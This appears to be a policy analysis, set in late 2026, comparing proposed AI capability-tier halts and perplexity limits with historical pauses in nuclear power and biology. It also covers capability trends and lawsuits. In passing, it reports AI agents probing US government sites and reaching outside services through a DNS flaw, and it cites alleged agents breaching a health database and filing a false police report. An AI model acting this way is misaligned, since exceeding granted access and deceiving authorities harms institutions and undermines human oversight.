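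On 30 November 2026, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a less drastic approach, in which AI companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and show that they have adequate safeguards before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Altman said in a statement that the limits could rise "as confidence in safety measures increases" (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*).

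The companies would need a common measure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text after pretraining. A model that always gave the correct next word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of eight. Better models score lower. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called loss. The companies would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

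A numerical limit is appealing because it is harder to argue about than a judgement that a model is "Critical". A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thought it a much better basis for pacing than computing power, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computers more efficiently. However, nobody knows at what value a particular danger begins, and the companies would still have to decide when they understood enough to move the limit.

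Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but objected to a limit based on loss. He argued that it would miss much of what makes models capable, because they learn many of their skills in reinforcement learning, after pretraining. He also argued that companies could easily game the limit, and that it would push them to put even more effort into reinforcement learning.

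Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* finds that, among reasoning models anyone can download, scores on a broad index of abilities rose 52% as fast at fixed perplexity as those of the best such models (range 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading companies, a year's progress would take about 1.9 years under a cap (range 1.3 to 2.9). Ivanov doubts that the result carries over neatly. Under a real cap, companies would spend more on the kinds of training it doesn't cover, so the delay would probably be shorter.

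## How far the precedents apply to AI capability tiers

AI companies have so far stopped training for days or weeks at a time, while halts in nuclear power and biology lasted from several months to half a century. The table compares the rules behind the main episodes. The last column is a judgement of how much the people deciding, or those pressing them, stood to lose by waiting.

| Case | Is the condition testable? | Who must supply what is missing? | Who decides? | Is there a deadline? | Who lies outside the rule? | Pressure to resume |
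|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GM crops in Europe, 1998–2004 | Only once the EU had written its labelling rules | The EU | The Commission and member states | No | Crops approved earlier | Weak at home, strong from exporters |
| California reactors, since 1976 | Yes, by federal approval of a disposal method | The federal government | The state Energy Commission and legislature | No | Four exempt reactors, and plants in other states | Weak until recently |
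| Swedish reactors, 1977–79 | No | Reactor owners | The cabinet | No | Reactors already running | Strong |
| Recombinant DNA, 1976–79 | Yes, in a laboratory | Biologists | The NIH director | No | Private industry, which mostly complied | Strong |
| Gain-of-function pause, 2014–17 | Partly | The government, by writing a policy | Funding agencies | Yes, missed | Privately funded work | Weak |
| DGOF suspension, since 2025 | Partly | Funding agencies, by setting up the review | Funding agencies | Yes, missed | Privately funded and purely computational work | Weak |
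| US reactor licensing, 2012–14 | Yes, by a court reading the study | The NRC | The NRC, subject to the courts | Yes, roughly met | Plants with valid licences | Moderate |
| Japanese restarts, since 2013 | Mostly | Reactor owners | The regulator, then local governments | No | No reactor | Strong |
| AI company tiers, 2026 | Abilities partly, safeguards hardly | The company | The company | No | Every other developer | Very strong |

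### Lessons from the older cases

An AI company decides whether its own safeguards are adequate, and it earns revenue from the model once it decides they are. Sweden is the closest precedent for this conflict of interest, because the cabinet ruled on the reactor owners' waste plan and the state power board was one of those owners. But the Swedish review was more independent, since the prime minister opposed nuclear power and outside geologists examined the rock.

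The NRC's halt of 2012 to 2014 suggests that a body will resume fairly soon if it wants to and can supply the missing item itself. AI companies have been much quicker. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped training its latest models in September 2026 after finding that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on federal websites. The company promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place. An incident prompted this halt, not a capability tier, but OpenAI makes the same kind of promise for its tiers.

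Training resumed on 1 October. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) puts the halt at 11 days, though Condon's dates imply about six. OpenAI announced the restart three weeks after it happened, by which time it had tightened security and barred internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The delay gave outsiders little chance to judge whether the new safeguards were adequate.

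Sweden and Japan both had finished reactors sitting idle. Sweden's cabinet gave way and accepted a doubtful waste plan, while Japan's regulator usually took years to review each restart and refused one reactor outright. The regulator was independent of the reactors' owners and of the ministry that promoted nuclear power, which probably helped it resist pressure to approve restarts. An AI company with a finished model is in a position much more like Sweden's, and without an independent judge, we should expect it to decide that its own safeguards are sufficient.

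The recombinant DNA rules worked well partly because a laboratory could count how often a weakened bacterium passed on its new DNA. AI tiers rarely have such a clear test. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's policy 25% for how well it defined its thresholds in numbers. The policy's threshold for faster AI research was fairly precise, but the company had not explained how it would measure the change. This is a practical problem because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers announced in 2025 that they could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold.

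The government missed its deadline in both gain-of-function cases, and each time scientists bore the consequences. The NRC, which had companies waiting and a court ruling to satisfy, more or less met its 24-month target. A deadline therefore seems to help only if missing it hurts whoever is responsible for meeting it. The present suspension also suggests that a law on AI tiers should not take effect before its reviewers are in place. Company tiers avoid that problem only because the reviewers already work for the company.

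### What each view predicts

Critics of undeclared bans expect that when an AI model reaches a tier without good enough safeguards, the work will stop without anyone admitting to having stopped it. They would be right if finished models waited far longer than a normal review, the reviewer neither accepted nor refused them, and new demands kept appearing, as they did in Europe. Written reasons for refusals, followed by approval for developers who addressed them, would show that the critics were wrong. Neither has happened yet, because a company that reviews its own models can always approve them. The critics' fear will become more realistic if a legislature gives the decision to an outside body.

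Someone who thinks a long wait can be right would expect the developer to stay stopped for as long as the danger lasts. The best evidence for this view would be a serious flaw that people found during the halt and would otherwise have missed. OpenAI's September halt is a small example. According to Radar Digital, experimental models had reached outside services through a flaw in DNS, the system that turns web names into addresses, and the company moved training offline. If a halt lasted years and no one learned anything, while other developers passed the same tier without harm, that would count against waiting.

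Supporters of hard conditions predict that the developer will invent the missing safeguard, while sceptics predict that it will redefine what it needs. OpenAI's work on Astra gives the supporters some evidence, since the company built expensive new monitoring and security within weeks of warning that the model might be Critical. As in Sweden, the way to tell invention from redefinition is to check whether the company set a pass mark before testing and kept to it. Outside confirmation would strengthen the case for real invention.

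Anthropic's policy shows why it matters to specify in advance which test results would mean a model had crossed a threshold. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) found that version 3.2, unlike earlier versions, did not do this for biological or chemical weapons. The paper also quotes Anthropic as calling one interpretation of its policy "a very literal reading of the current language" and saying it "will likely revise" the wording. Version 3.3 revised the chemical and biological threshold. The new wording may well describe the danger better, but when a company changes a threshold as its models approach it, readers can't easily tell whether it is correcting the threshold or weakening it.

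In the earlier invented example of a $1 billion permit, building the safeguard gained the company $400 million on average. A company that judges its own compliance could instead spend $20 million persuading itself that it qualifies, and gain $980 million. The tier rule by itself therefore gives the company little reason to build the safeguard. Companies do resist doing this, but because they care about their reputations, worry about lawsuits, and employ people who fear the technology.

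So far the record fits the third view best, although it shows more redefinition than that view's supporters would like. The record covers only a few companies and about a year of models near the highest tiers.

### Two years at the speed of AI

A halt that was tolerable for reactors could change who leads in AI. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated for METR that the length of tasks AI can handle doubles about every 3.6 months. Task length is the time a skilled person needs to do the task, and a model's limit is the length at which it succeeds half the time.

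If the length of tasks that models can handle keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it would double 6.7 times during a two-year halt like the NRC's. Developers outside the halt would then have models that could handle tasks about a hundred times as long as today's. Public models can now handle tasks of up to 27 hours, so the new limit would be around 2,700 hours, or well over a year of full-time work.

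| Length of halt | Example | Doublings | Growth outside the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 days | OpenAI, September 2026 | 0.1 | 7% |
| 6 weeks | Anthropic's delayed training run | 0.4 | 30% |
| 11 months | Three Mile Island, until fuel loading resumed | 3.1 | 8 times |
| 24 months | About the length of the NRC's waste halt | 6.7 | 100 times |

The hundredfold figure is sensitive to the doubling time. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take over each task and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10%. But even a 10% change would put two-year growth anywhere from about 67-fold to 170-fold. The check also could not test whether METR used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, which could bias the trend.

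A more basic objection is that the tasks are unlike ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared projections based on METR's measure with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the projected lengths were 33 times those OpenAI observed and 41 times those Google observed. Naam also found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly than the projections between June and October. If abilities on real work doubled only half as fast, they would grow tenfold outside a two-year halt.

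Even tenfold growth would be a serious problem for a company that halted alone. It could recover some of the loss by learning from what its rivals released, but its reviewers would have spent two years on a model far out of date. A halt covering every developer would avoid the gap, but people would then have to weigh the added safety against two years of lost benefits.

The arithmetic is a good reason to test models often and prepare safeguards early. It is a weaker reason for quick approval, because rapid growth also gives a company less time to notice that a safeguard has stopped working.

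### Comparisons with nuclear power and biology

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to think about AI. Most concern weapons, strategy or international control, but a fairly new group looks at domestic safety regulation. In that group, Wasil and colleagues want AI developers to demonstrate that certain risks stay below limits fixed in advance, as nuclear operators do. Several others want a single outside body to oversee the companies. Stein and colleagues would let private auditors check security and management but leave the most important model tests to a public body.

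*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines. It recommends safety cases and borrows from how nuclear law assigns responsibility for huge losses. It also warns against "superficial adherence to predetermined safety procedures", and the falsified earthquake data at Hamaoka supports that criticism.

Hatz calls this group of works "quite optimistic" and describes its main subjects as risk limits, oversight, liability and learning from accidents. Hatz's account doesn't cover what should happen if developers can't demonstrate safety as required. A rule that makes developers prove safety first can stop all the work it covers if nobody knows how to supply the proof. Anyone who proposes such a rule should say who would work on the missing proof and what would happen in the meantime.

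Critics of the nuclear analogy point out that AI is software, develops faster, belongs mostly to private companies, and is hard to inspect. They also say the world agreed on the danger of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima but doesn't agree on the danger of AI. Some of these objections are stronger against comparisons with weapons than with power stations. Private companies owned many American reactors, and people never agreed on the danger of spent fuel or altered viruses, but regulators halted the work anyway.

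The point about software is harder to answer, because a model is a set of files that a thief can copy, and a company that stops offering it can't recall the stolen copies. A reactor stays in one place, and inspectors can see whether it is running. Sastry and colleagues, cited by Hatz, note that the release of a trained model has no direct nuclear parallel. Biology has a closer one, because a pathogen multiplies and anyone can copy a published method, which was the issue in the 2011 argument over the H5N1 papers. Halting work on a dangerous AI model therefore protects people only if the company has already secured it against theft, so security has to come first among the safeguards.

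Inspection may be less of an obstacle than critics think. Baker, whose work Hatz also reviews, argues that governments could make it manageable by concentrating on the chips that train AI. Inspecting chips reveals the size of a training run, but tiers depend on what the model can do, so reviewers also need access to the model and to company data. METR had unusual access at Anthropic but could publish only a minority of the evidence it found most informative, because Anthropic said the rest might help other developers move faster. Judges and critics could read the NRC's waste study in full, but publishing the evidence that an AI tier has been applied properly may speed up the AI development that the tier is meant to slow.

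Reactors also differ from AI in who benefits when one country stops. If Japan shuts an unsafe reactor, people living nearby are safer whatever France or China does. An escaped virus or an uncontrolled AI system could cause harm across borders, so a country that stops alone gives up all the benefits of its own work but gets only part of the protection. The pathogen rules are therefore the better guide to the problem of rivals abroad, though they have not solved it, because they apply mainly to federally funded research and miss private laboratories and most work in other countries.

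The 2026 pathogen policy also has a gap in its coverage of AI. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* reports that the policy doesn't prohibit purely computational research, even to design new biological agents, unless an "entity of concern" takes part. The policy applies once someone proposes to make the agent. The White House will convene a group to monitor the AI work rather than restrict it.

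This leaves much of the protection to DNA suppliers. In June 2026 Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and others asked lawmakers to require screening of online orders for synthetic DNA. AI companies can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but they can't make DNA suppliers check their customers. If a biological weapons tier came to depend on such screening, AI developers would, like California's utilities, be waiting for a safeguard that only others could provide.

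International agreement on a halt also looks distant. In September 2026 President Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed to share information on AI dangers and coordinate on safety, but Trump then said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", Condon reported.

Hatz replies to the critics that a comparison can be useful even when the technologies differ, because it also helps to learn that a nuclear policy wouldn't work for AI. That is fair, but it makes the analogy very hard to refute, since both a good match and a bad one count in its favour. The comparison is more useful when it yields a prediction that could turn out wrong, such as that companies that judge their own safeguards will rarely stop for long.

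### The lawsuit of November 2026

Court rulings caused the NRC's 2012 halt and much of the AEC's 1971 halt, but the judges only required better environmental studies and did not have to decide whether reactors were safe.

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits asked a California court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new AI models, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026). *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports more specifically that they seek to bar more capable systems and to stop AI from conducting or directing research into such systems by itself.

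The suit relies on California's law against unfair business practices. It accuses the companies of creating a public nuisance, meaning harm to public health and enjoyment, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with the July break-in at Hugging Face, then alleges that AI agents gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and submitted a false report to Philadelphia police.

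Much of the complaint quotes the companies themselves. It cites Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" and a statement in Anthropic's share prospectus that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. These quotations are good evidence that the companies knew of the risk, but they don't show how a court should decide when the risk is low enough. A judge who wanted to let development resume on conditions would have to write the standard and find someone to apply it, and there is no AI regulator to send the question back to.

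The plaintiffs say the threat from AI forced them to divert resources from other work, a claim presumably meant to establish their right to sue. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) noted the next day that no company had filed a response and no court had ruled on the allegations.

Two other actions against OpenAI ask for conditions that resemble the older rules. In September, Florida asked a judge to stop the company from developing new models without outside oversight, and the motion was still pending in mid-November. If the judge agrees, OpenAI may have to wait for an overseer, as American virologists are now. In October, eight states asked for an order against self-improving AI unless OpenAI can ensure that the models share human values. There is no accepted test for that, so a judge could interpret "ensure" as strictly or loosely as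 Swedish politicians interpreted "absolutely safe".

Companies that try to slow down together also risk antitrust lawsuits. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Altman told OpenAI's staff in September that he might seek a voluntary pause with rival companies. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that AI users in Florida and California have since sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google, arguing that the companies illegally restrained competition by publicly agreeing to "pace the frontier". If that claim succeeds, companies will probably need a law that requires or permits a joint halt before they can agree on one.
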